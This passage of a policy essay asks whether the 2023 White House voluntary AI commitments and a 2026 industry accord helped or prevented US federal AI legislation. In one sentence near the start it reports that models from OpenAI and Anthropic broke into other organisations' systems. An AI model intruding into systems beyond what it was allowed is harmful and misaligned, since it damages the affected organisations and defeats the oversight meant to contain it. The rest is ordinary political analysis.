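The 2023 commitments had not led to a federal law by September 2026. The United States had another one-page promise instead, and the White House was less definite about legislation than it had been three years earlier. Five of the accord's six signatories had already promised in 2023 to test new models for cyber risks, at least in some circumstances. Models from two of those five, OpenAI and Anthropic, later broke into other organisations' systems. The earlier promises evidently did not prevent the kind of failure that led to the new ones, although the 2023 text contained little about agents that act on their own.

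The second deal is much weaker evidence about why no federal law passed. Trump signed it after revoking Biden's executive order on AI and arguing that regulation would hold American companies back. He would have had the same reasons to prefer an industry agreement even if no company had promised Biden anything. The accord reportedly began with a conversation at a dinner, and nothing in that account suggests that its drafters were trying to repeat or replace the 2023 deal.

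The 2023 commitments could have made the 2026 accord easier by showing that competing companies would sign a common text at the White House. They could equally have helped people who wanted a law. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, mentions developers' voluntary commitments to the White House while arguing that many "building blocks" of a frontier safety framework already exist. This fits the view that the commitments were a bridge to regulation. But in 2025 OpenAI had also presented voluntary agreements as a reason for relief from state laws, so the same promises could support either view.

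The 2026 accord fits the economists' account of how promises prevent laws better than the 2023 deal does. The threat of regulation was greater after the break-ins, a company leader wrote the first draft, and the Speaker praised the result while declining to promise a bill. In that account, the law's supporters then give up, but this has not happened. Warner carried on, and in November Sara Jacobs and her colleagues published their outline of the SAFE AI Act. If the accord prevents a law, the evidence is more likely to come from the Congress that meets in January 2027, where members who oppose a bill can cite the auditors that companies have already hired.
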